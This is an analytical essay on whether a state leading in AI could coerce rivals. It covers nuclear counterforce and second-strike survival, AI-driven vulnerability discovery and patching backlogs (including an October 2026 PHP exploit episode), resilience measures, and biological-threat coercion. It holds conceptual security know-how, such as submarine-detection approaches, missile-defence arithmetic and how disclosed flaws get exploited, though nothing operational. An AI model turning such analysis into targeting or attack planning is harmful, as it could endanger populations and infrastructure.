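| Advantage | Where it arises | Is the defence ready in time? | Does one failure undo it? | Does it need the leader's technology? | Can defence deny the advantage? |
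|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear disarmament by first strike | Forces that the leader can find and hit | Hidden forces already exist, but new ones take years | No, a few surviving warheads may be enough | Rarely | Mostly, for states with well-hidden forces |
| Conventional war | Weak defences abroad, arms factories at home | Mines and drones in months, an arms industry in years | Sometimes, if the attacker breaks through | Often, for chips and satellites | Partly |
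| Cyber coercion | Flaws in the victim's systems | Patches in days, new industrial equipment in years | Often, unless services also work offline | Often, for the best AI tools | Partly |
| Biological threats | People without immunity or protection | Filters and masks beforehand, vaccines months later | Often, because disease spreads | Sometimes, for vaccine design | Partly |
| Economic pressure | Dependence on the leader's goods and markets | Stocks in months, new suppliers in years | Rarely | Often, for chips and cloud services | Partly |
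| Political influence | Division and distrust in the victim's society | Slowly | Rarely | Yes, if people get news and advice from the leader's AI | Partly |
| Faster growth and science | The leader's home | No defence applies | – | – | No |

The nuclear case is unusual because the attacker has to be nearly perfect. Someone who wants to black out a city or start an epidemic may need to succeed only once, but a state that wants to disarm a nuclear rival must neutralise almost every weapon within minutes, without a rehearsal.

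### Conventional war and political influence

In a conventional war, AI could help an army find targets faster and break into its opponent's command systems. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon nevertheless guesses that better surveillance and targeting will favour defenders, because attackers expose themselves when they cross open ground. This would mainly help countries that already have modern missiles, mines and drones. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette (2026) recommends that American forces use AI to support mass, deception, cyber resilience and "mission command", which lets junior officers act without waiting for detailed orders. Smaller countries could copy much of this, but few could match the output of an AI leader that had automated its arms factories.

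Political influence is harder to measure. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, cites a controversial study in which AI changed strongly held opinions about 15% of the time. That could swing a close election, but it is far from control of a country. Fearon expects AI propaganda to produce more distrust and division, rather than mass agreement with whoever runs the AI. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that leaders could resist manipulation if their own AI advisers checked the arguments. A government that rented its AI advisers from the leading state would have less protection.

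### Limits on "wonder weapons"

Predictions of AI dominance often rely on a breakthrough weapon that nobody can counter. Fearon points out that if AI can do anything physics allows, there is no sensible way to plan for it, so he looks for tasks that even a superintelligence could not do. One is predicting a coin toss in a room it can't observe. If a general tosses a coin in private to choose between two routes, studying past campaigns won't reveal the choice. If ten missile launchers each hide in one of two identical tunnels, the chance of guessing all ten correctly is 1 in 1,024, however intelligent the guesser. The attacker could strike all 20 tunnels instead, but would need twice as many warheads.

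*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025) distinguishes what an army would gain from better decisions from what it would gain from faster ones. Better decisions are of limited use against opponents who avoid being predictable. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 relied on deceiving the French and British about the main direction of attack. If they had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off the German army. An AI might have recognised the plan as the best gamble available, but it could still have failed.

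Faster decisions could help a drone swarm overwhelm a local defence, but opponents adapt, as both sides in Ukraine have done with jamming and nets. Heavy fire also destroys equipment quickly, so an army that makes decisions faster still has to wait for replacements.

Weisiger adds that a military AI would probably have blind spots that opponents could exploit. He extrapolated from 2025 models, so this may be less true of later ones. His point about replacements does not depend on AI making mistakes, but it would weaken if the leader could produce weapons much more cheaply than anyone else. Much of the argument about nuclear forces concerns that possibility.

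### What a second strike protects

A second strike is nuclear retaliation by forces that survived a first attack. A state that can carry one out can destroy an attacker's cities without first defeating its army. According to Fearon, this turned major conflicts between nuclear powers from wrestling matches, where size and strength count, into auctions, where each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome.

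North Korea shows how much protection nuclear weapons give. In a March 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment says the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea, yet little ability to coerce it on issues it cares about.

Faster growth alone would therefore not let an AI leader conquer a nuclear state. The leader would have to find and destroy the state's weapons, cut the links its government uses to order retaliation, or stop the missiles that survive. It would probably need to combine these methods, since none is likely to work perfectly.

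### Finding and destroying the weapons

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar. Low-frequency sound travels far, but the sea distorts it and adds noise. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

AI could combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites to find submarines. AI Frontiers describes large constellations of radar and laser satellites. The radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and the laser satellites can detect even a stationary one within about 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Satellites would get only temporary sightings, so underwater drones would have to follow the submarine.

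Winter-Levy doubts that this would make the oceans transparent. Most underwater drones have low endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances, so the attacker would need an enormous number of them. The defender could jam sensors, play submarine recordings underwater, or keep the real submarines in well-protected waters near home. Fearon passes on a suggestion that Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal, and China in Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of enemy navies.

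Submarines have been vulnerable before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States often succeeded in tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than its own and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Even then, Winter-Levy says, the United States could not have carried out a fully disarming strike.

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. AI is better suited to finding these, because the United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. By narrowing down where a launcher might be, AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to bombard. The defender could cover roads with netting, build decoy trucks, and move the real ones at night or under cloud. In a crisis, the defender could attack satellites to open gaps in their coverage. Only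 attacking satellites requires advanced technology.

An attack without warning would be easier because most nuclear weapons sit in known places in peacetime, as Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of the AI Frontiers article. Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, bombers stand at airfields, and most submarines are in port. The attacker would have to find the few submarines at sea and hit everything else before the victim could launch. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders would need more than 15 to assess the warning and order a response. A state that fears such an attack can keep more launchers and submarines on patrol, but this is expensive and increases the risk of accidents.

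Even a very good attack would probably leave some weapons intact. Suppose a state has 100 separate launchers and submarines, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all 100 only about 37% of the time. According to Winter-Levy, one missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

### Cutting the command links

An attacker might instead try to block the order to retaliate. The American command network has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, command centres and radio links. AI might help an attacker locate mobile command posts. But some states have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit by a large nuclear weapon, so locating them would not be enough to destroy them.

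Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to weaken these networks, and the hardest to assess. States already isolate much of their nuclear equipment from outside networks, a precaution called air-gapping. Weisiger argues that AI would have no reliable way around an air gap. Attackers sometimes get across one, as Stuxnet did in Iran, probably on a USB stick. But they could not test an attack on the real command network without risking discovery, and the victim might interpret the intrusion as the start of a nuclear war.

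Cutting off the government may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if an attack destroyed its national command. A successful cyberattack would therefore be more likely to delay retaliation than prevent it, though the attacker could use the delay to hunt for the remaining weapons.

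### Stopping the missiles that survive

Missile defence would not have to stop a whole arsenal if a first strike had already destroyed most of it. Suppose that 200 warheads survive and that defences stop 95% of them:

200 × (1 − 0.95) = 10

Ten warheads would arrive, enough to devastate several large cities. Even if defences stopped 99%, two would arrive.

Current defences fall far short of this. Pimpale counts 44 American interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If every shot were independent, the United States would need four interceptors per warhead to stop at least 95% of warheads, or 800 interceptors for 200 warheads. If each warhead travelled with nine indistinguishable decoys, it would need 8,000.

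Interceptors in orbit could hit missiles during launch, before they release decoys. But the interceptors would keep circling the Earth, so at any moment most would be too far from the launch site to help. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 orbiting interceptors. Pimpale thinks that AI could make about 100,000 affordable. If the number needed rises in proportion to the number of missiles, 100,000 interceptors could destroy around 60 Hwasong-18s launched together from one area, or fewer missiles of a faster type. That might be enough to stop the missiles that survive a first strike, but not a full salvo by a major nuclear power.

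The argument that AI could make missile defence affordable rests on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of stopping it. In AI Frontiers' illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million. If AI reduced the interceptor's price to $100,000, defence would become cheaper than attack. Decoys could make defence more expensive again. With nine convincing decoys and four interceptors for each object, stopping one missile would take 40 interceptors costing $4 million. The outcome would then depend on whether AI could identify the real warhead and how cheaply the other side could make better decoys.

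A state facing a strong missile shield could also deliver its weapons by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon suggests that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country in advance, much as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. Such weapons would be dangerous to hide and control, but they make it hard for the leading state to be confident that it is safe.

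### Why a few warheads may deter

Nuclear experts disagree about how much it matters if a defence stops most, but not all, of an attack. Many academics think that even if a first strike destroyed 90% of Russia's or China's weapons, retaliation with the remaining 10% would be so devastating that the attacker would have gained nothing worth having. American policy has long followed another view, damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On this view, an imperfect first strike still has value, if only because it makes American threats more believable.

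Under both views, a handful of warheads could still deter an attack, because a leader already growing richer from AI may not think a war is worth losing even a few cities. The leader might still attack if it expected its rival to attack first.

The leader would also have to trust its own estimate. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who gave the interview alongside Winter-Levy, imagines an adviser telling the president that AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. The president might reasonably ask how anyone could know that the AI had seen through every decoy, since a wrong answer could mean losing New York.

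Some leaders might accept more damage than others. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* warns that a state with an automated economy would depend less on its civilians and might take greater risks with their lives. According to AI Frontiers, more accurate missiles could use much smaller warheads, reducing deaths in the target country from millions to perhaps tens of thousands. That might make leaders more willing to attack, but it would not protect their own cities from the enemy warheads their attack failed to destroy.

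### Whether a wide AI gap could break deterrence

Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI, while Pimpale argues that a state with a large enough AI lead could break deterrence. They agree that a disarming strike would be extremely difficult today. They disagree about whether a state with weaker AI could adapt its forces as quickly as the leader found new ways to destroy them.

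Winter-Levy and Lalwani think defence could usually prevent a disarming nuclear strike, because the attacker needs near certainty and the defender only has to create doubt. AI can also help the defender hide. A 2019 War on the Rocks article described "fog of war machines", automated planners that would fill an opponent's sensors with misleading data. A state could even add signs of fakery to its genuine radio traffic, so that an opponent's AI could not learn to tell real from fake. Fearon reports a stronger claim by Edward Geist of RAND, that combining all the sensor data needed for a disarming strike may be computationally intractable, meaning no realistic amount of computing power would be enough. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

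Pimpale expects the leader to answer each countermeasure faster than the defender can produce the next, because AI would do most of the leader's research and engineering. He estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead could develop the ability to disarm a nuclear rival in two to five years. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that China would keep its deterrent because it has its own AI industry. Russia has many warheads but little AI, so its economy and forces could become obsolete. Smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to disarm or pressure.

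The slow pace of nuclear programmes supports Pimpale's argument. Generous and colleagues note that even modest modifications to American warheads typically take a decade. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), gives a hypothetical example in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, before the last of the 12 submarines had made its first deployment, the science would be decades ahead of anything the Navy had planned for. The sensors would still have to be built and deployed across the oceans.

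A state could also protect its existing warheads without redesigning them, by building decoys, changing patrol routes or dispersing its launchers. The attacker also has slow work to do. Pimpale acknowledges that physical experiments would eventually limit the pace of research however capable AI became. The Trump administration estimates that its planned missile shield, Golden Dome, will take three years to build, which *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls generous. Even if a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027, 100,000 interceptors would probably not be in orbit in 2028.

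Rapid progress in software is more worrying because rivals might not notice it. They would see thousands of new satellites, but they might not see that the leader had become much better at interpreting data it already collected. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast AI progress could create periods of vulnerability and change their conclusion. States with few submarines at sea and most of their launchers in known garrisons would be in the greatest danger. The largest nuclear powers look likely to maintain deterrence through the first years of a wide AI gap, provided they use that time to adapt.

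### Small demands and states without nuclear weapons

A secure second strike mainly protects a state's vital interests, not its ports or terms of trade. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how the AI leader could exploit this with a series of limited demands, backed by deniable attacks on industry and research. Each concession might seem too small to risk war over, but together they could leave the victim powerless. The leader would also take a risk, because it could not know which demand would provoke a nuclear response.

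States without nuclear weapons might rely on an ally that has them. If China led in AI and threatened Japan, the United States could threaten to intervene, but China might doubt that Washington would risk Los Angeles to save Tokyo. An alliance with several nuclear members is harder to disarm. Pimpale notes that a state attacking the United States might have to deal with British and French weapons too. If the United States itself applied the pressure, its allies would have to look to Britain and France for nuclear protection.

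A state without a dependable nuclear ally has to make itself hard to invade, coerce and govern. Mateusz, writing on LessWrong, points to the wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States failed to impose its will on much weaker opponents. Weisiger adds that people who suspect foreign AI propaganda may resist an occupier more fiercely. But those wars did terrible damage to those countries, and a country that leads in AI may not need to occupy anyone to get trade concessions or access to minerals. A country without nuclear weapons that refuses such demands depends heavily on keeping its essential services and supplies going.

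## Cyber defence against a rival with better AI

Water companies, ports and hospitals all run on software, so a rival with better AI could try to coerce a country by breaking into their systems. An intruder usually relies on a flaw, meaning a mistake in a program that lets outsiders do something its makers never intended. Defenders remove a flaw in four steps:

1. Someone finds it.
2. The finder reports it to the program's maintainers.
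3. The maintainers write and release a patch.
4. Everyone who uses the program installs the patch.

An attacker can start work after the first step. AI has made that step much faster for both sides, while the other three steps still depend largely on people and on equipment that may be decades old.

### Finding flaws has become easy

Language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding software flaws, rose from under 20% at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). By 13 November, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 in the standard list of known flaws, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), according to Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker counted slightly fewer, but still more than twice its total for all of 2025. VulnCheck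 thinks researchers found most of the new flaws with AI's help, according to Loupia's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026).

Attackers have used few of these flaws. VulnCheck has evidence of real attacks for about 1.4% of them, and *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports a similar share (14 of 1,061) among flaws found with AI. In the first half of 2026, attackers used about 200 flaws within a month of publication, much as in the two previous years.

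This is mildly reassuring about criminals, but it is weaker evidence about a hostile state, which might save the best flaws it finds for a crisis, leaving no attacks to count. Attackers are also getting faster. Garrity found that the median time from a flaw's publication to a known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

### Reports arrive faster than fixes

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model so that they can find flaws in critical software. Anthropic also scans open-source programs itself, and Anthropic (2026) published these totals for 2 November:

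| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| AI found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or the firms reported it to maintainers, sometimes without review | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |

People had reviewed only about one in six of the possible flaws, and maintainers had patched about 12% of those reported to them.

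Anthropic's public ledger, a separate record of the same programme, looks worse. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a VulnCheck review counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more that maintainers had received. In the eight weeks to 2 November, the ledger gained 11,813 findings and only 15 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

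However, the ledger leaves out a lot of repair work. It excludes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own products (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). Anthropic reports that one release by the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Large firms with security teams can probably keep up better than the volunteers who maintain much open-source software.

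Those volunteers also have to deal with mistaken reports. Anthropic now offers open-source projects free scans, and VulnCheck found that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and not yet assessed the other nine. Since late October, curl has asked people to report less serious flaws in public so that more volunteers can help assess and fix them, although attackers can read these reports too.

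AI could do more of the work of patching software. Google DeepMind's Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, suggest using it to patch critical infrastructure quickly, before attackers have comparable tools. Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, imagine organisations writing their own patches instead of waiting for the software's maker, but ask whether these patches would be correct and who would be liable. A hospital that altered the software in its scanners might lose the manufacturer's support.

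Researchers conventionally give software maintainers 90 days to patch a flaw before publishing its details, but Anthropic plans to allow only 30 days for serious flaws from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The shorter deadline would give a rival's AI less time to find the same flaw before a patch is ready. But if maintainers miss the deadline, attackers could learn about a flaw that has no patch yet.

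### How long systems stay exposed

Releasing a patch can briefly increase the danger, because attackers can compare the new version with the old one to find the flaw it fixes. Greig (2026), in *Google*, quotes a Google analyst who thinks attackers may find it easier to use AI on published patches than to discover new flaws.

The danger then depends on how quickly people install the patch. Suppose that half of the remaining unpatched systems receive it every *h* days. After *t* days, the share still exposed is

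2^(−t/h)

About 97% of systems are still exposed after one day if *h* is 20 days, compared with 50% if *h* is one day. The last column of the table is for the case where 10% of systems can never receive the patch.

| Days since the patch | Half patched every 20 days | Half patched every day | Half patched every day, but 10% never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 50% | 55% |
| 7 | 78% | 0.8% | 11% |
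| 20 | 50% | Almost none | 10% |
| 60 | 13% | Almost none | 10% |

Faster patching helps enormously in the first weeks. After that, the systems that nobody can patch make up nearly all of the remaining danger.

Cloud companies can update thousands of servers in hours. A power company may have to wait for a planned shutdown to update a turbine's controls, and the manufacturer may no longer exist. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists distribution, integration, organisational capacity and cost as barriers that can delay a fix or prevent its use.

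Operators also have good reason to test patches before installing them. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. AI could test a patch on a simulation of a power station overnight, but technicians would still have to visit old equipment that cannot receive updates remotely.

One response is to patch the most dangerous flaws first. Since June, the American cybersecurity agency CISA has told federal agencies to consider whether a system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. Agencies must fix the worst cases within three days. Prioritising in this way makes sense while attackers use only 1.4% of flaws, but a rival with better AI might exploit many that criminals ignore.

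### The PHP emergency of October 2026

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In 2026, security researchers reported two critical flaws in it after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. An attacker could use the flaws to run code on a web server without logging in.

AI did not discover every bug from scratch. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that PHP's small team of maintainers already knew of one. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes an out-of-memory error that turned into a way to run code. Such an error can look like an ordinary crash until someone works out how to exploit it.

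The people who knew about the flaws were supposed to stay silent until Thursday 22 October. On Tuesday, screenshots of an attack tool called PHP2Shell leaked, along with a short video, and the security company watchTowr confirmed the flaws were real. PHP's developers brought the release forward to Wednesday. Daubois writes that the rumours were right about the severity but wrong about most of the details people needed to know what to do.

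Someone outside the group had known even earlier. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports attempted attacks on 17 October, four days before the patches. Amazon spotted one on the decoy servers it runs to attract attackers.

Many website operators were unprepared and spent the day the patches were released finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had worked, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. Attacks increased soon after the patches came out, and many servers were still running outdated versions of PHP.

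By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no reports of the mass break-ins many had feared. *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a further serious flaw for which PHP did not plan an emergency patch.

PHP's defenders had help that a country facing a hostile AI leader might lack. The researchers who found the flaws reported them, and people around the world worked on the same problem at once. A hostile state would keep the flaws it found secret, and could attack ten programs like PHP in the same week. It might also disrupt a country without breaking in, since a believable rumour about a flaw could persuade cautious operators to take their services offline.

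### Removing whole classes of flaws

A country cannot patch a flaw that only its rival has found. Suppose, with arbitrary numbers, that the rival's AI has found 1,000 flaws in the software behind the country's essential services, and that the country's own AI finds 95% of them. Even if everyone patched those immediately, the rival would still have 50 left to exploit.

It is hard to tell how much the findings of different AI systems overlap. VulnCheck warned that other people would find the flaws Anthropic had found before they were fixed, and duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reported findings duplicated others from Anthropic itself.

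Defenders can avoid this guesswork by making certain kinds of flaw impossible. Many serious flaws are memory errors. A program written in C or C++ might reserve space for a 20-letter name and then store a 200-letter one, overwriting whatever lies next to it. An attacker who controls the extra letters may be able to take over the program. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java prevent this by checking the length or by not compiling the unsafe program.

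Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of the flaws in its Android phone system to 24% in five years, mainly because its developers wrote new code in memory-safe languages. They did not have to rewrite everything, since old code tends to become safer as people find its flaws. Rewriting could still help industrial equipment that nobody updates, but its owners would have to replace or reinstall the software.

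Memory-safe languages protect only against memory errors. About 70% of the flaws with public CVE records on Anthropic's dashboard involve such errors, but the others include login bypasses, which a programmer can create in any language.

Formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, can rule out a wider range of mistakes. A proof can cover every input the specification allows, while a test that tries a million inputs might still miss the one that causes a crash. A separate program checks each step, so people can rely on the proof even if an AI wrote it.

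Formal verification used to take so much work that it was practical only for small, critical programs. Proving the correctness of seL4, the core of a secure operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that the AI model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Claude had to patch bugs in some of the libraries first. Anthropic describes the project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*.

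The proofs cover less than the phrase "123 secure libraries" suggests. For a library used with RISC-V chips, for example, the proof shows that certain test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs, programs that run several tasks at once, or programs that use the library in other ways. A program free of memory errors can also still show a patient's records to the wrong person, and an employee can still give away a password.

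A proved property of a program holds however clever the attacker's AI is, provided that the specification and its assumptions are right. Publishing the proof could also show a rival that attacks that depend on violating that property would fail. For a trailing state, proving such properties may be a better investment than trying to match the leader at finding flaws one by one, though covering the most important programs would take years.

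### A safer end state and a dangerous transition

Defenders might eventually win this contest because they control their own code, can inspect all of it, and can block a release until AI has checked it. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that defence probably has more to gain from automation, because AI makes attacks more efficient without making them more effective.

Dan Lahav, who heads the AI security company Irregular, accepts that the long run could be good, with AI checking every line of code and patching flaws before attackers can use them. But in *The End-State Fallacy* he warns against assuming that the next few years will resemble that end state, because AI is currently increasing offensive capability faster than defensive capacity. Irregular sells security testing to AI companies and would benefit if they took his warning seriously, but the Glasswing backlog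 supports the warning.

Attackers also get clearer feedback. Montenegro (2026), in *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend*, points out that a successful break-in proves the attack works, whereas no equally easy test shows that a defence will hold. AI learns well from tasks with a clear result, so it improved at attacking first. Formal verification partly corrects this imbalance, because a proof either passes the checker or fails.

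Each new model can leave systems exposed again by finding flaws its predecessors missed. Suppose a new model comes out every 60 days and maintainers release patches at once for the flaws it finds. If half of the remaining unpatched systems install the patches every 20 days, about 13% are still exposed to one batch of flaws when the next arrives. Developers can give defenders a head start, as Anthropic tried to do with Glasswing. A state seeking dominance would instead keep its best model for itself, and might deny its rivals access to the best defensive tools.

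The computer worms of 1999–2004, self-spreading programs that mostly exploited insecure Microsoft software, are a useful precedent. In Lawfare, a former defender at a bank recalls that the bank's sound security practices made no difference, and cites an estimate of over $250 billion in losses at today's prices. Microsoft then put much more effort into security, and in 2004 it turned on the Windows firewall by default. Defence improved only after five expensive years, and nobody was using the worms to extract concessions from governments.

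A temporary advantage can be enough for coercion if the victim makes a permanent concession. But the leader would have to use its advantage carefully, because each attack may reveal the flaw it exploits, which everyone can then patch. A state with only a few useful flaws would be reluctant to use one for a minor demand, but a state whose AI finds hundreds every month could soon replace it.

### Making a break-in worth less

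Even very fast patching leaves some systems exposed. If operators patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems each day, about 3% are still vulnerable after five days, which would be roughly three of a country's 100 water utilities. The country's ability to refuse a demand then depends on what an intruder can do once inside those systems.

Segmentation divides a network into parts with strict limits on what passes between them. An intruder who takes over a water utility's email should not be able to reach its pumps. In 2021, criminals locked the business computers of the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline. The company shut down the pipeline itself as a precaution, which caused fuel shortages along the East Coast, and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. If its managers had fully trusted the separation between the business computers and the pipeline's controls, they might have kept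 the pipeline running.

Manual fallback means staff can run a service without its usual computers. It limited the damage from the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, but it requires enough staff who know how to do it. A utility that has replaced its operators with AI agents may have none.

Backups allow a victim to rebuild its systems without the attacker's cooperation. They need to be offline, or the attacker can destroy them as well. Some should be months old, in case the attacker has been quietly altering data for weeks. Staff also have to fix the original flaw before they reconnect the systems, or the attacker can quickly use it again.

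The Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro combined these methods in 2019. After criminals encrypted its files, it ran some plants by hand, restored its data from backups and refused to pay. The criminals got nothing, although the attack still cost the company tens of millions of dollars.

These measures multiply each other's effect. Suppose a rival breaks into 20 water utilities and each loses all service for 30 days. The total loss is

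20 × 1 × 30 = 600 utility-days.

Now suppose that segmentation protects the pumps in half of the utilities, manual operation keeps 80% of the water flowing in the rest, and backups shorten the recovery to five days:

10 × 0.2 × 5 = 10 utility-days.

The rival has broken into as many networks but caused a sixtieth of the harm. The numbers are arbitrary. A capable attacker would also look for a way to defeat several measures at once, such as taking over an administrator account that controls both the network's barriers and the backups. But none of the three measures requires the defender's AI to be as good as the attacker's.

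Backups cannot make stolen information private again. In 2020 someone blackmailed patients of the Finnish psychotherapy company Vastaamo by threatening to publish their therapy notes. A rival with better AI could do the same to a minister or a general. Organisations can reduce this danger only before a theft, by collecting less sensitive information, deleting what they no longer need and keeping the rest where few people and programs can read it.

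## Biodefence against coercion with biological threats

A country with secure networks can still be vulnerable to threats against its people's health. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no system for checking that its members comply. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's essay collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024) cites a survey which found that 23 countries had or probably had a biological weapons programme at some point since 1915. Most gave it up. A state with a lead in AI might find such weapons more tempting if its AI helped it protect its own people first.

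### What a state could gain by threatening disease

Much of a biological weapon's coercive value comes from fear. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States and closed a Senate office building for about three months. A government that receives a believable threat has to worry about panic and absent workers before anyone falls ill. If an epidemic followed, hospitals and ports would lose staff when the country needed them most, and an offer of vaccine in return for concessions would be hard to refuse.

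The AI leader might also be able to use a natural epidemic to coerce other states. If it had the only treatment, it could attach political conditions to every shipment.

Contagious diseases make awkward weapons because they can spread back to the state that released them. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection, Emma Curran and Nir Eyal argue that simply telling governments this could discourage them from developing the most dangerous pathogens. A state's threat to release such a pathogen is also hard to believe, because doing so would endanger its own leaders.

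A state could free itself from this restraint by vaccinating its own people first. Curran and Eyal imagine a vaccine that protects 97% of people against a highly lethal disease. If the disease reached everyone, a country of 100 million could still lose 3 million people, along with many of its trading partners abroad. A nearly perfect vaccine would prevent most of that loss. A very good vaccine could make the weapon easier to use, much as the walls did in The Course Correct's example. Curran and Eyal doubt that any state could secretly develop such a vaccine, be sure that it worked and give it to everyone. AI might help with the development, but nurses would still have to give millions of injections, which foreign governments would probably notice.

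### Why terrorists are a different problem

A state that uses coercion wants something from its victim, so it has little reason to make a threat it expects to fail, but a group with apocalyptic beliefs may only want to kill people. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January that most individual attackers are disturbed, which makes their behaviour unpredictable and irrational almost by definition, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Prior's argument that repeated failure discourages terrorists depends on them having a cause that failure could damage, and a lone attacker may not have one.

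Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane, also writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, therefore recommend different approaches to terrorists and states. They would mainly limit what terrorists can do, for instance by restricting their access to materials and expertise. They would try to influence the intentions of states, which have far more resources, by making programmes more visible, identifying who was responsible for an attack and holding them to account.

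Terrorists may also be worse than states at getting around defences. A commenter on the forum post *Countermeasures & substitution effects in biosecurity* points out that many uncoordinated attackers might each strike once and never adapt. A vaccine against one familiar disease could then be more useful against them than against a state that can choose a different weapon.

### Noticing an outbreak early

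Most medical tests look for one disease at a time. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample of sewage or air, so it can detect a virus that nobody was looking for. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) presents two years of data from a network called CASPER. The network's 27 sites, spread across nine states, serve 13 million people, or about 4% of Americans. The results matched known trends in Covid-19, influenza and RSV, another respiratory virus. This is good evidence that the method can track familiar diseases, but it doesn't show how soon the method would detect a new one.

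The cost is modest by defence standards. Sequencing a billion fragments, roughly what CASPER does for each sample, now costs less than $1,000. IFP, an American think tank, recommends spending up to $100 million a year, or about 30 cents per person, on a national system.

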